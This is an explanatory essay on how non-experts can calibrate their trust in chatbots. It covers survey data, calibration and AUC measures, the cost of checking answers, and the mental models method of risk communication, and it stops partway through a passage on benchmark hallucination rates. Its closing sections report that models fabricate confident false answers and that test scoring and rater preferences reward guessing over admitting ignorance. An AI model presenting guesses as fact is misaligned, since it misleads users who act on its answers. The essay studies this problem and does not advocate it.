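# What non-experts need to understand about language model failures to trust chatbots appropriately

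## What it means to trust a chatbot to the right degree

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. Each is built on a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text that is likely to come next, and then train further to follow instructions. The chatbot is the whole product, which often adds web search, a memory of earlier conversations and other tools to the model.

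People ask chatbots about symptoms, contracts, savings and work. Some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one, so readers have to choose whether to act on an answer as it stands or check it first. A false answer about a drug dose can injure the person who acts on it, while checking every answer uses up the time the chatbot could have saved. Trusting a chatbot to the right degree means making this choice well over many answers. Explaining what "well" means here requires a rough picture of where the answers come from, a few definitions and a little arithmetic.

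### How a chatbot produces an answer

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Lin (2026) describes the stages of building a model, beginning with pretraining. Developers take a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model takes in the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine its output, so that the token that really came next receives a higher probability. Training minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A p of 0.5 brings a penalty of about 0.7, and a p of 0.01 a penalty of about 4.6. The result is a very detailed approximation of how text tends to continue, rather than a table of ready-made sentences. The weights stay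 fixed once training ends, so the model does not keep learning from its conversations, although a company may store them and use them to train a later version.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text rather than answering questions, so developers train it further on curated pairs of instructions and good responses. They also collect human judgements about which responses are better and turn these preferences into a reward signal, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lin stresses that both steps change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral core. They push the model towards answers that human raters judge helpful, harmless and honest, but these answers are not necessarily true.

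A chatbot builds its answer one token at a time, usually with some randomness. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. A system that always takes the most likely token will pick the first. A system that samples will pick the second about one time in seven, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and at 0.5 the software squares and rescales them, which raises the first token's probability to about 96%. The person asking normally sees none of these numbers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) points out that users have to judge how sure the model is from its wording alone.

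The last ingredient is the context, which is everything the model receives as input for a given answer. It includes standing instructions from the company, the conversation so far, any documents the user has uploaded and whatever a memory feature has retrieved from earlier sessions. Web search also works through the context. The model outputs a search request, the surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the context, and the model continues from there. Calculators and databases work the same way. One answer in a conversation can therefore rely on the weights alone, while the next relies on a web page the software has just fetched. The chance that an answer is right depends on the question, the context and the product's tools as well as the model, so no single accuracy figure applies to a chatbot.

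### Who uses chatbots, and for what

In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 51% said they use a chatbot, up from 33% in August 2024. The earlier question asked whether people had ever used one, which would also count those who tried it once and stopped, so the change in wording cannot explain the rise. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that more than one billion people worldwide use ChatGPT each week.

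Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that 24% used a chatbot daily. The most common purpose was searching for information (42% of all adults), and 38% of employed adults used chatbots for work. Fewer adults used them for medical advice (20%), news (13%) or emotional support (10%). Use falls steeply with age, from 66% of adults under 30 to 23% of those aged 65 and over. However, 60% of adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so some people who never open a chatbot must also decide whether to rely on AI-generated text. Politics is a minor use so far. Shortly before the November midterms, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that 8% were doing so.

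Chatbot errors about health can do serious damage. In the June survey, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, asked about eight specific reasons for consulting a chatbot and found that 34% of adults had at least one of them. A quarter used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Four months earlier, only 20% had reported seeking "medical advice" from chatbots. The difference is probably due more to how the questions were asked than to growth, since overall chatbot use barely changed in between. Many people who ask a chatbot to explain a blood test may not think of the reply as advice.

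Polls by KFF, a US health policy research organisation, found a similar level of use. One poll of 1,343 adults, which ended in early March, found that 32% had used AI for physical or mental health information in the past year (KFF, 2026). A second, of 2,480 adults in May, found that 29% did so at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024 (KFF, 2026).

### Trust and reliance

Research on automation distinguishes trust from reliance, though everyday speech uses "trust" for both. Trust is an attitude, the degree to which a person expects the system to be right or helpful. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output, with or without checking it. The standard reference is Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, and Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance most when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected,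 for anyone to understand the automation completely. This applies well to chatbots, because hardly anybody can trace why a chatbot gave a particular answer, so people rely on their general attitude toward it instead.

KFF's March poll measured trust and behaviour separately. Among people who had used AI for physical health advice, 69% trusted AI tools a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, against 18% of those who had not. Yet 58% of the same users said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. This is an imperfect measure of how many checked the AI's advice, since some had probably planned the visit anyway. Among those who used AI for health, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. People can also rely on AI more than they trust it. The cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for turning to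 AI for 19% of users, and a person with no affordable alternative may act on an answer they only half believe.

Lee and See describe two ways for reliance to go wrong. Misuse is relying on automation where its assumptions do not hold, and disuse is rejecting capabilities it has. They add that treating reliance as all or nothing is a simplification, because it comes in degrees. A chatbot user, for example, can copy an answer into an email or take only a search term from it. Experiments still need outcomes they can count, and *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) uses the usual definitions, under which accepting a wrong answer is overreliance and rejecting a right one is underreliance. The corresponding attitudes are overtrust, which is expecting more of the system than its accuracy on the task warrants, and undertrust, which is expecting less.

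*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a paper on automated driving, defines a user's trust as calibrated when it corresponds exactly to the system's objective capabilities and actual performance, a definition that goes back to work by Muir in 1987. This is a sensible start, but it is incomplete for chatbots, because a person can know exactly how often a chatbot errs and still have no idea which of its answers are wrong.

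### Calibration and discrimination

In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a weather forecaster who predicts a "30% chance of rain" every morning will match the record perfectly over a year, but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella today. The forecaster has calibration, which means that their confidence in a set of answers matches the share of them that are right. They lack discrimination, which is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

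Both have standard measures, and Steyvers and colleagues apply them to people judging a chatbot's answers. For calibration they use the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort all the answers into bins according to the confidence that the person gave them. In each bin, take the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and find the gap between the two. Then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it. In symbols, with N answers in M bins:

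ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence, and acc(Bₘ) is the share that were right. An ECE of zero is perfect. Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, overconfidence and underconfidence both raise the ECE, and the ECE alone is not enough to tell which is present.

For discrimination the measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. Its name comes from a graph, but it has a simpler meaning. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUC is the probability that the person was more confident in the right one. To compute it, compare every right answer with every wrong one:

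AUC = (1 / (N₊ × N₋)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ s(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, and Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the confidence in the i-th right answer and the j-th wrong one. The score s is 1 if Cᵢ is higher than Cⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 if Cᵢ is lower. An AUC of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print counts ties as 0. Counting them as ½ matters when people use only a few confidence levels. Otherwise, someone who gave every answer the same rating would get an AUC of 0 instead of 0.5.

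If a person's confidence in every answer drops by ten points, the ECE will generally change, for better or worse, but the AUC will stay the same because the answers are still ranked in the same order of confidence.

In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true, as were 69% of those who use AI for health at least monthly. These are self-assessments, and testing them requires comparing people's confidence in each answer with whether it is true. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people did little better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

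### When checking pays

Neither measure takes account of what is at stake, and the decision to check plainly depends on it. Let p be the probability that an answer is right, L the loss from an error that goes unnoticed and c the cost of checking. A person who relies on the answer unchecked loses nothing with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p)L. A person who checks pays c for certain. If the check always catches and repairs an error, there is no further loss. Relying unchecked is therefore the better choice when

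(1 − p)L < c

or, rearranged, when p is greater than 1 − c/L.

The second form gives the break-even level of confidence. Suppose a chatbot supplies a restaurant's opening hours, a phone call to confirm them takes two minutes, and a wasted trip takes twenty. The break-even point is 1 − 2/20, or 90%. Suppose it also supplies the deadline for an appeal against a court ruling. Looking up the deadline takes ten minutes, and missing it would do as much harm as losing a hundred hours of work, so the break-even point is above 99.8%. Someone whose confidence in both answers falls between these two levels should leave the first unchecked and look up the second. If checking an answer takes as much time as an error would waste, checking is never worthwhile.

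A user does not know p and has to use their own confidence instead, so the calibration and discrimination of that confidence matter.

### One hundred answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Checking an answer takes 3 units of effort and always repairs an error, while an unnoticed error does 12 units of harm, measured on the same scale. Checking is then worthwhile when the user's confidence that an answer is right is below 1 − 3/12, or 75%.

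User A knows that chatbots of this kind are right four times in five, so A is 80% confident in every answer and perfectly calibrated. The expected loss from an unchecked answer is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4, which is less than 3, so under the checking rule A checks nothing. A therefore misses all 20 errors and loses 240.

User B has some sense of which answers are risky. B is 95% confident in 74 of them, of which 4 are wrong, and 40% confident in the other 26, of which 16 are wrong. B follows the rule and checks only the 26. B loses 26 × 3 = 78 on the checks and 4 × 12 = 48 on the four unchecked errors, for a total of 126, little more than half of A's loss.

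B's calibration is slightly worse than A's. In the first group, 70 of 74 answers are right, or 94.6%, against a confidence of 95%. In the second, 10 of 26 are right, or 38.5%, against 40%. The weighted average of these gaps gives B an ECE of 0.007, compared with zero for A. But B is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. There are 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. B is more confident in the right answer in 70 × 16 = 1,120 pairs, equally confident in both in 440 (70 × 4 plus 10 × 16), and more confident in the wrong answer in the remaining 40. Each tie counts as half, which adds 220, so B's AUC is 1,340 / 1,600, or about 0.84. A ties on every pair, so its AUC is 0.5.

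Now A reads a warning that chatbots make mistakes and lowers every rating from 80% to 70%. A then expects to lose 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 units on each unchecked answer. That is more than the 3 units A loses by checking one, so A checks all 100 answers and loses 300 units. A catches every error but ends up 60 units worse off than before the warning.

| User | Confidence | Answers checked | Cost of checks | Cost of missed errors | Total loss | ECE | AUC |
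|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% in all | 0 | 0 | 240 | 240 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 95% in 74, 40% in 26 | 26 | 78 | 48 | 126 | 0.007 | 0.84 |
| A after the warning | 70% in all | 100 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

Lowering trust therefore does not necessarily improve it. As long as A has the same confidence in every answer, A can only check all of them or none, and the lower of the two totals is 240. Raising or lowering that confidence cannot bring the total near 126. The same ten-point warning would not change which answers B checks, because B's ratings would fall to 85% and 30% and stay on the same sides of the 75% line.

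A general warning can still help when people are overconfident in the answers and the stakes are high enough that correcting this changes what they do. Suppose an unnoticed error loses the user 20 instead of 12, which moves the break-even point to 85%. A user who is 95% confident in every answer checks nothing and loses 400. A warning that lowers this confidence to the true 80% makes the user check everything and lose 300. B still does better, losing 158.

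The example also assumes that checks never fail. If a check catches only a share q of errors, it is worth making when (1 − p)qL is greater than c, so poor checks are worth making less often. If checks catch four errors in five, B's loss in the original example rises from 126 to about 164, and the loss from checking everything rises from 300 to 348. Checks can fail in practice too. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and let them consult any other source. Half of the answers were wrong. Consulting another AI source was associated with higher accuracy, but ordinary web search was not.

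In the same experiment, whether participants checked an answer depended more on views they already held, such as their prior trust in chatbots, than on the properties of the answer. Some checked regardless, like A after the warning, and others accepted answers by default, like A before it. Unlike these participants, B has some idea of which answers are likely to be wrong, which even an accurate general opinion about chatbots does not provide.

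## The mental models method of risk communication

To give people user B's sense of which answers are risky, a warning or lesson has to contain the right facts, but specialists know far more about language models than it can include. The mental models method is a way to choose those facts. A mental model is a person's working picture of how something behaves and why. The method compares lay people's mental models with what specialists know, and builds a message around the differences that affect decisions. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the early 1990s for hazards such as radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman describe it in detail in *Risk Communication* (2001).

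### From numbers to explanations

*Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) describes how organisations that manage hazards learn to talk to the public in stages. At first they believe they only have to get the numbers right. When the public doubts them, they release the numbers, and when few people understand the numbers, they try to explain them. Later stages add comparisons with familiar risks, an account of the benefits, courtesy and finally partnership with the people affected.

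The mental models method belongs to the explaining stage of risk communication, where the difficulty is deciding what to explain. To decide which risks to explain, the researcher Merz modelled patients' decisions about carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear an artery in the neck, and calculated how much it would help a patient to learn about each risk. Only a few of the many possible side effects made any practical difference. Fischhoff notes that this approach assumes people start out knowing nothing and need only a few figures to make a decision. Other people want to know how a risky process works, for example because they have to operate equipment or follow a public debate. Chatbot users are mostly in this second group, because they have to judge for themselves how likely an answer is to be wrong.

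### The five steps

The review *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* divides the method into five steps: an expert model, interviews, a survey, a draft message and an evaluation. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, also list five steps but do not include the survey.

The first step is to draw an influence diagram, a chart of factors and decisions joined by arrows. An arrow means that knowing one factor should change the prediction of another, as knowing a person's age changes the prediction of severe COVID-19. Researchers first ask members of the audience about their goals and options, then build the diagram from the scientific literature and conversations with specialists. They call this the expert model, although no single expert needs to have all of it in mind. The book's chapter *Creating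 an Expert Model of the Risk* cautions that much expert knowledge is too detailed or peripheral to help the audience, so the decision people face should determine what goes into the diagram. One study of ionising radiation, described in Nuclear Engineering International, based its expert models on interviews with around 30 nuclear experts.

The next step is to hold open-ended interviews with the audience, usually a few dozen at most. The radiation study interviewed about 15 people in each of four countries. The radon interviews opened with the request "Tell me what you know about radon and any risks it poses" (Bostrom, 1994, in *Risk Perception, Communication, and Management*). The interviewer then asked in turn about exposure, health effects, testing and reducing the risk, comparisons with other risks, and the respondent's own home. Directive tasks, such as sorting photographs, came last.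 The order matters because a question like "Did you know that radon can be removed?" gives away the answer.

The researchers then code each transcript against the diagram. Suppose a respondent says that radon "comes up through the cellar floor, and once it's in the walls you never get it out". A coder matches the first half to the arrow from soil gas to indoor air. The second half matches nothing in the diagram, so the coder records it as a possible misconception about reducing the risk. Arrows that hardly any respondents mention indicate possible gaps in their knowledge. A statement with no match can also show that the expert model is incomplete. In Kenya, food safety experts could not see why farmers rejected a disinfectant dip for poultry carcasses. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff report that consumers did not want dipped carcasses because they feared the chemicals, which the experts had not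 considered.

The third step, the confirmatory survey, measures how common each belief is. Researchers draw its questions from the interviews and the diagram's basic concepts, and word them in the respondents' own terms as far as possible. In the radon work, people could mark a statement "true", "maybe true", "don't know", "maybe false" or "false", which separates a firm misconception from a guess.

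Drafting begins with choosing what to leave out. The interviews and survey typically turn up many more misconceptions than a message of modest length can address, according to the chapter *Development and Evaluation of Communications*. Ideally, the researchers would calculate what share of people would decide differently if they learned each fact. Suppose 60% of people hold one misconception, but correcting it changes the decisions of only 2% of them. Another 20% hold a second misconception, and correcting it changes the decisions of half of them. Correcting the first changes the decisions of 1.2% of all people and correcting the second changes those of 10%, so the second should take priority even though it is rarer. A difference between the expert and lay models that leads people to worse decisions, as the second misconception does, is called a critical gap.

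The simplest test of a draft is a think-aloud session, in which members of the audience say whatever comes to mind as they read. It reveals passages that readers find unclear, misinterpret, or dislike for their tone. The researchers revise the draft and test it again. They then compare its effect on readers' knowledge, and preferably on their behaviour, with the effect of an existing message or no message.

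### Radon and the belief that contamination lasts

In the late 1980s, experts and the public disagreed sharply about how serious a problem radon was. Bostrom reports that experts put it at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems in a 1987 study for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), while the public placed it at or near the bottom of 25 in opinion polls. Radon has no smell or colour, but a home test kit can detect it, so householders had to decide whether to test.

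The main links in the expert model form a chain:

radon in the soil → entry through cracks and gaps → concentration indoors → dose to the lungs → lung cancer

Other factors also affect the chain. Ventilation lowers the concentration, time spent at home raises the dose, and smoking greatly raises the chance that a given dose leads to cancer. The householder decides whether to measure the concentration and whether to pay for changes to the house that reduce entry, such as a pipe and fan that draw gas from under the floor and release it outdoors.

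The interviews turned up a belief that broke this chain near its end. People assumed that radon was a long-lasting contaminant, like the toxic material at an abandoned waste site, when householders can in fact fix the problem readily. The physics is simple. If radon enters a house of volume V at a rate E, the concentration settles at

C = E / (V × (a + d))

where a is the rate at which outdoor air replaces indoor air and d is the rate of radioactive decay. Radon has a half-life of 3.8 days, so d is about 0.008 per hour, and a might be 0.5 per hour. Cutting E by 80% therefore cuts C by 80%, and the excess halves about every hour and a half. Even in a sealed room with no new supply, less than half a percent of the radon would remain after a month. The lay belief contains some truth, because the soil goes on producing radon and the level stays high until somebody changes the house.

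This misconception matters because it makes testing look pointless. Suppose a test costs $20, one house in ten has a high radon level, a repair costs $1,500, and the household values the protection at $6,000. For someone who knows that the repair works, testing is worth 0.1 × (6,000 − 1,500) − 20, or $430. For someone who thinks nothing can remove radon, the result cannot lead to a useful repair, so testing is worth −$20. The second person could reasonably refuse to test even after learning exactly how dangerous radon is, but would have a reason to test after learning that repairs work.

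### The new brochures against the official one

The EPA already distributed a radon brochure, the *Citizen's Guide*. Atman, Bostrom and colleagues (1994), in *Designing Risk Communications*, used the method to produce two new ones. These contained roughly the same expert facts as the EPA's but did better on other criteria for content, structure and organisation. The review of the method, which counts seven comparison brochures in this study, also reports that the new brochures had a clear advantage in structure but none in coverage.

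A companion paper, *Evaluating Risk Communications* (Bostrom, Atman and colleagues, 1994), compared two radon brochures developed with the mental models method with an existing one. According to the review, the researchers randomly assigned undergraduates to a new brochure, the existing brochure or an unrelated filler task. The study used think-aloud sessions, problem-solving questions, a seven-item multiple-choice test and a 58-item true-false test, which covered expert concepts and common misconceptions and let readers express uncertainty. Readers of the new brochures did better on knowledge and commented more favourably on what they had read. This is decent evidence that the new brochures taught more, but weaker evidence that they would affect whether people test their homes for radon, because few undergraduates make that decision and the study did not measure whether anyone tested.

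A larger study that did not use the mental models method shows that the best way to explain a risk can depend on how success is measured. In *Communicating radon risk effectively*, researchers gave 2,300 homeowners one of six explanations of the risk: four experimental booklets, the *Citizen's Guide* and a one-page fact sheet. They measured how much people learned, whether their sense of the risk matched the radon level measured in their home, and whether they felt they had enough information to decide. The fact sheet did badly on all three measures, and no booklet was clearly best on all of them.

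### Informing, persuading and frightening

The 1986 edition of the EPA guide was meant to help readers understand radon and decide whether to act. The 1992 edition was meant to "encourage risk reduction" and told people that they should test their homes. Bostrom calls the first aim education and the second advocacy. The mental models method aims at what she calls decision support, a kind of education that gives people what they need to choose well by their own values.

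Filling gaps in knowledge is also education, but it has no rule for deciding which gaps matter. Bostrom's example is that lead is one of radon's decay products, which is true but doesn't help a homeowner lower the radon level. A lesson on how a language model splits text into tokens could be just as unhelpful if readers can't use it to decide whether to check an answer.

Persuasion starts from the behaviour that the communicator wants. According to work by Witte that Bostrom cites, a fear appeal, which is a form of persuasion, depends on threat, the sense that a danger is severe and personal, and efficacy, the sense that one can control it. Fear appeals that work usually offer a specific action with quick results, and a 1988 review by Job concluded that positive reinforcement may do better than fear. Radon advice needs efficacy too, so persuasion and decision support can produce similar sentences,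 but they differ in what counts as success. A frightening message about chatbots would succeed completely as a fear appeal if every reader went on to check every answer, yet checking every answer is what left user A worse off after the warning. Decision support succeeds when people check the appeal deadline but not the restaurant's opening hours.

The distinction is harder to keep in practice. Whoever draws the influence diagram decides which outcomes to include, and a diagram that includes injury from bad advice but leaves out the cost of a doctor's visit will lean towards caution. Interviews partly protect against this, because people mention the costs they care about.

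### How well the method works

The review, whose search ended in February 2014, found over 100 papers that applied the method. Only 12 of them designed a message and tested it. Another 90 stopped earlier, typically after describing the differences between experts and the public. All 12 reported some positive effect. The method's inventors took part in seven of the 12, and the results of those seven were no better than those of the other five.

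This evidence is limited. Eight of the 12 studies compared the message with a separate control. The others compared formats, tested people before and after, or measured scores against the 50% expected from guessing. Only five reported random assignment, and only four tested the message specifically on its intended audience. In most cases the same researchers wrote both the message and the knowledge test, which favours their message if the test covers facts that the control leaves out. Studies that found no effect may also have gone unpublished. One of the two strongest designs was a randomised German trial of brochures on contraceptive pills. Both groups learned, but the trial found no difference between the method's brochure and the competing one in knowledge, attitudes or intentions.

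The other strong trial, by Downs and colleagues, measured behaviour. It gave adolescent girls in US cities an interactive video about sexually transmitted disease, a book with the same information, or a brochure. Knowledge did not differ significantly between the groups. But in clinical tests over six months, girls given the book or brochure were twice as likely to receive a diagnosis as those who saw the video. The video group also reported less sexual activity for the first three months, though not for the next three, and reported condom use did not differ on every measure. Since the book had the same content as the video, the benefit may have come from the format, so the trial is better evidence for the video than for the method used to choose its facts.

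### Objections

One objection is that experts disagree, so there is no single expert model to compare people's beliefs with. They disagree even about what "risk" means. Bostrom lists formal definitions that include the seriousness of the worst outcome and the average expected loss, which can rank the same hazards differently. An influence diagram can accommodate much of this disagreement, because experts who dispute the strength of a link can still agree that it exists. When they dispute its existence, honest communicators have to disclose the disagreement or leave the point out. Experts can also share a blind spot, as in Kenya, and their agreement would not reveal it.

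A more practical difficulty is the time the method takes. A related study of uncertainty in hazard science, *Differences in perceived sources of uncertainty in natural hazards science advice* (2024), interviewed 31 people in New Zealand for 60 to 90 minutes each, which makes 31 to 46 hours of recordings to transcribe and analyse before drafting can begin. The effort can still be worthwhile. Lay participants in that study talked more about control and safety, while scientists talked about formal models of risk and likelihood, so a message in the scientists' terms could easily miss the audience's concerns. It is unknown whether a quicker method would work nearly as well, and the studies in the review cannot show this because they rarely reported how the control messages were developed.

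Small interview samples are less of a problem than they seem if a survey follows. If a share f of the public holds a belief, and each holder would mention it, the chance that n randomly chosen people all fail to mention it is (1 − f)ⁿ. Fifteen interviews would miss a belief that 20% of people hold about 3.5% of the time, and a belief that 5% hold 46% of the time. Thirty interviews would still miss the rarer belief 21% of the time. A few dozen interviews will therefore find the common beliefs but miss many of the rare ones. They are too few to measure accurately how common a belief is. If 6 people in 15 hold it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 68%. A random survey of 1,000 people narrows this to about three percentage points either side. Sample size remains a serious problem for studies that skip the survey and call a belief widespread because several interviewees held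 it.

The most serious doubt about the method is whether better knowledge changes what people do. Of the 12 tested messages, researchers measured the effect on behaviour for only one, about sexually transmitted disease. Behaviour changed, but without a measurable advantage in knowledge. Because the method selects facts for their effect on decisions, it is reasonable to expect it to do better than general education. The radon arithmetic shows how it could, but only measuring behaviour can confirm this. That is easier with chatbots than with radon, because researchers can give people a set of answers, some of them wrong, and record within an hour which ones they accept, reject or check.

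### How far anyone has applied it to chatbots

Mayer and Bruine de Bruin (2014), in *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications*, discuss how to adapt the method to public decisions about emerging technologies, and offer strategies for four challenges that practitioners may face. The method needs some adaptation for chatbots, which differ from radon. Companies replace their models several times a year, while the physics of radon stays the same, so a chatbot diagram should rest on causes of error that outlast a particular version. The diagram also needs an arrow for the product's tools, since an answer based on a fetched web page can fail differently from one that relies on the weights alone. A householder decides about radon once or twice, but a chatbot user decides whether to trust an answer many times a day, usually in seconds, so a message for chatbot users has to be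 simple enough to apply that quickly.

No published study appears to have taken chatbots through all five steps. Separate pieces of research cover parts of most of them.

| Step | What exists for chatbots | What a full application would add |
|---|---|---|
| Expert model | Explanations of how language models work, such as Lin's | An influence diagram that leads to the decision to rely or check |
| Interviews | Interviews about how people think chatbots work | Coding of the transcripts against that diagram |
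| Survey | Polls on use, trust and confidence, such as those by KFF and Pew | Measures of how common each belief from the interviews is |
| Draft message | General warnings and lessons | Facts chosen because they close critical gaps |
| Evaluation | Experiments on confidence and checking, such as those by Steyvers and colleagues and Yazan and colleagues | A test of the resulting message against an ordinary warning, with reliance as the outcome |

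The interviews and the polls are not linked, which is a weakness. KFF's polls show how many people trust AI for health information, but two people with the same level of trust can hold quite different beliefs. One may think the chatbot looks everything up in a medical database, while the other may have checked a dozen answers and found them sound. The same warning would probably affect them differently.

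## The expert model: why language models give false answers

The mental models method begins with an influence diagram. Nobody seems to have published one for the decision to act on a chatbot's answer. The diagram below is new and based on the research literature. It has not been reviewed by a panel of specialists, which the full method requires.

### An influence diagram for acting on an answer

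The user's options are to act on the answer as it stands, check it first or ignore it. Seven factors bear on the choice: the question, the context supplied, the model's knowledge, its tendency to guess, the wording of the answer, the check available to the user and the cost of an error. The arrows run as follows:

question + context + model's knowledge → whether the model can produce a right answer

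whether it can + tendency to guess → right answer, wrong answer or "I don't know"

tendency to guess → wording of the answer

wording + question → user's confidence

user's confidence + available check + cost of error → act, check or ignore

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long they have to appeal against a court ruling. The deadline depends on the court, but the context doesn't include which court it was. The weights may hold an old rule, or rules for several countries. The chatbot could respond with a question about which court it was, but it may instead give a number of days with no sign of doubt. Checking the deadline takes little effort compared with the harm of missing it.

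The diagram has no strong arrow from whether an answer is right to how it is worded, so users can't reliably tell good answers from bad ones by their tone. The probabilities a model gives to possible answers do carry some information about its reliability, but users don't see them, and training can make them less informative. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, an older model, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

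### Fabrication

A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each was a day and month, the same format a correct answer would have had.

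Their explanation starts with pretraining, and it holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. Consider the task of sorting plausible statements into valid and false ones. A language model can do this, because it gives every statement a probability, and a cut-off on that probability divides the statements into two groups. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also produce false statements:

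error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − V/E − δ

The sorting error rate is measured on an even mix of valid statements and random false ones. V is the number of plausible statements that are valid, E is the number that are false, and δ measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text and "I don't know" is not an option, the model has no basis for telling the right date from the other 364. It therefore sorts right dates from wrong ones no better than a coin toss, and its sorting error rate is one half. With one valid date, 364 false ones and δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Picking a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

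The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how many are missing from it, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model that has just finished pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Large models rarely make mistakes about Einstein's birthday, which appears many times. Users should therefore be more suspicious of an exact detail about an obscure person, product or court case than of a well-known fact. Models can also repeat errors from the training text, though later training removes some of these, including common misconceptions.

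### How test scores reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it has no basis for an answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". The tenth gives at most partial credit for "I don't know".

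Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One replies "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 4 of the 40 right and scores 64. The second model ranks higher although it gave 36 false answers.

The proposed remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold t in the question. The average score from answering is then

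p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at t = 0.9. With a penalty of 3, the model that guesses scores 64 − 108 = −44, while the cautious one still scores 60.

The best threshold depends on what the user stands to lose. Suppose "I don't know" sends the user to look up the answer, which loses them c, while acting on a wrong answer loses them L. An answer is then better than "I don't know" only when p exceeds 1 − c/L, which is also the break-even level for checking. Setting t to this level gives a penalty of L/c − 1. In the earlier examples, the penalty would be 9 points for the restaurant's opening hours and 599 for the appeal deadline. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harms, because the harms differ between tasks and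 users. They would instead state a somewhat arbitrary threshold, so that developers at least know what to aim for.

### Objections to the guessing argument

Kalai and colleagues base their argument about scoring on incentives; they did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it fabricated less. Human ratings can also encourage fabrication. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains models on those preferences, so a plausible fabrication can receive a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. If this effect is large, changing the tests would remove only part of the cause.

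A more pessimistic objection is that nothing can remove fabrication completely. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed list and a calculator, and output "I don't know" to everything else. The two groups disagree partly because they define hallucination differently. The proof counts any mismatch with the true answer, which would seem to include "I don't know", while Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as valid. Their definition is more useful here, because an admission of ignorance is much less dangerous to a user than a false deadline. However, their program would be a poor chatbot because it couldn't answer most questions.

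There is also evidence that models could guess less than they do. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues, which found that larger models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Such a model could decline to answer when its confidence is low. This may be harder with open questions about obscure facts, because they have many possible answers.

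### What the error figures mean

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test by an independent firm that compares AI models, shows how widely the tendency to guess varies. It covers factual recall in business, health, law, the humanities, science and software. The net score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining, which is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate":

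wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)
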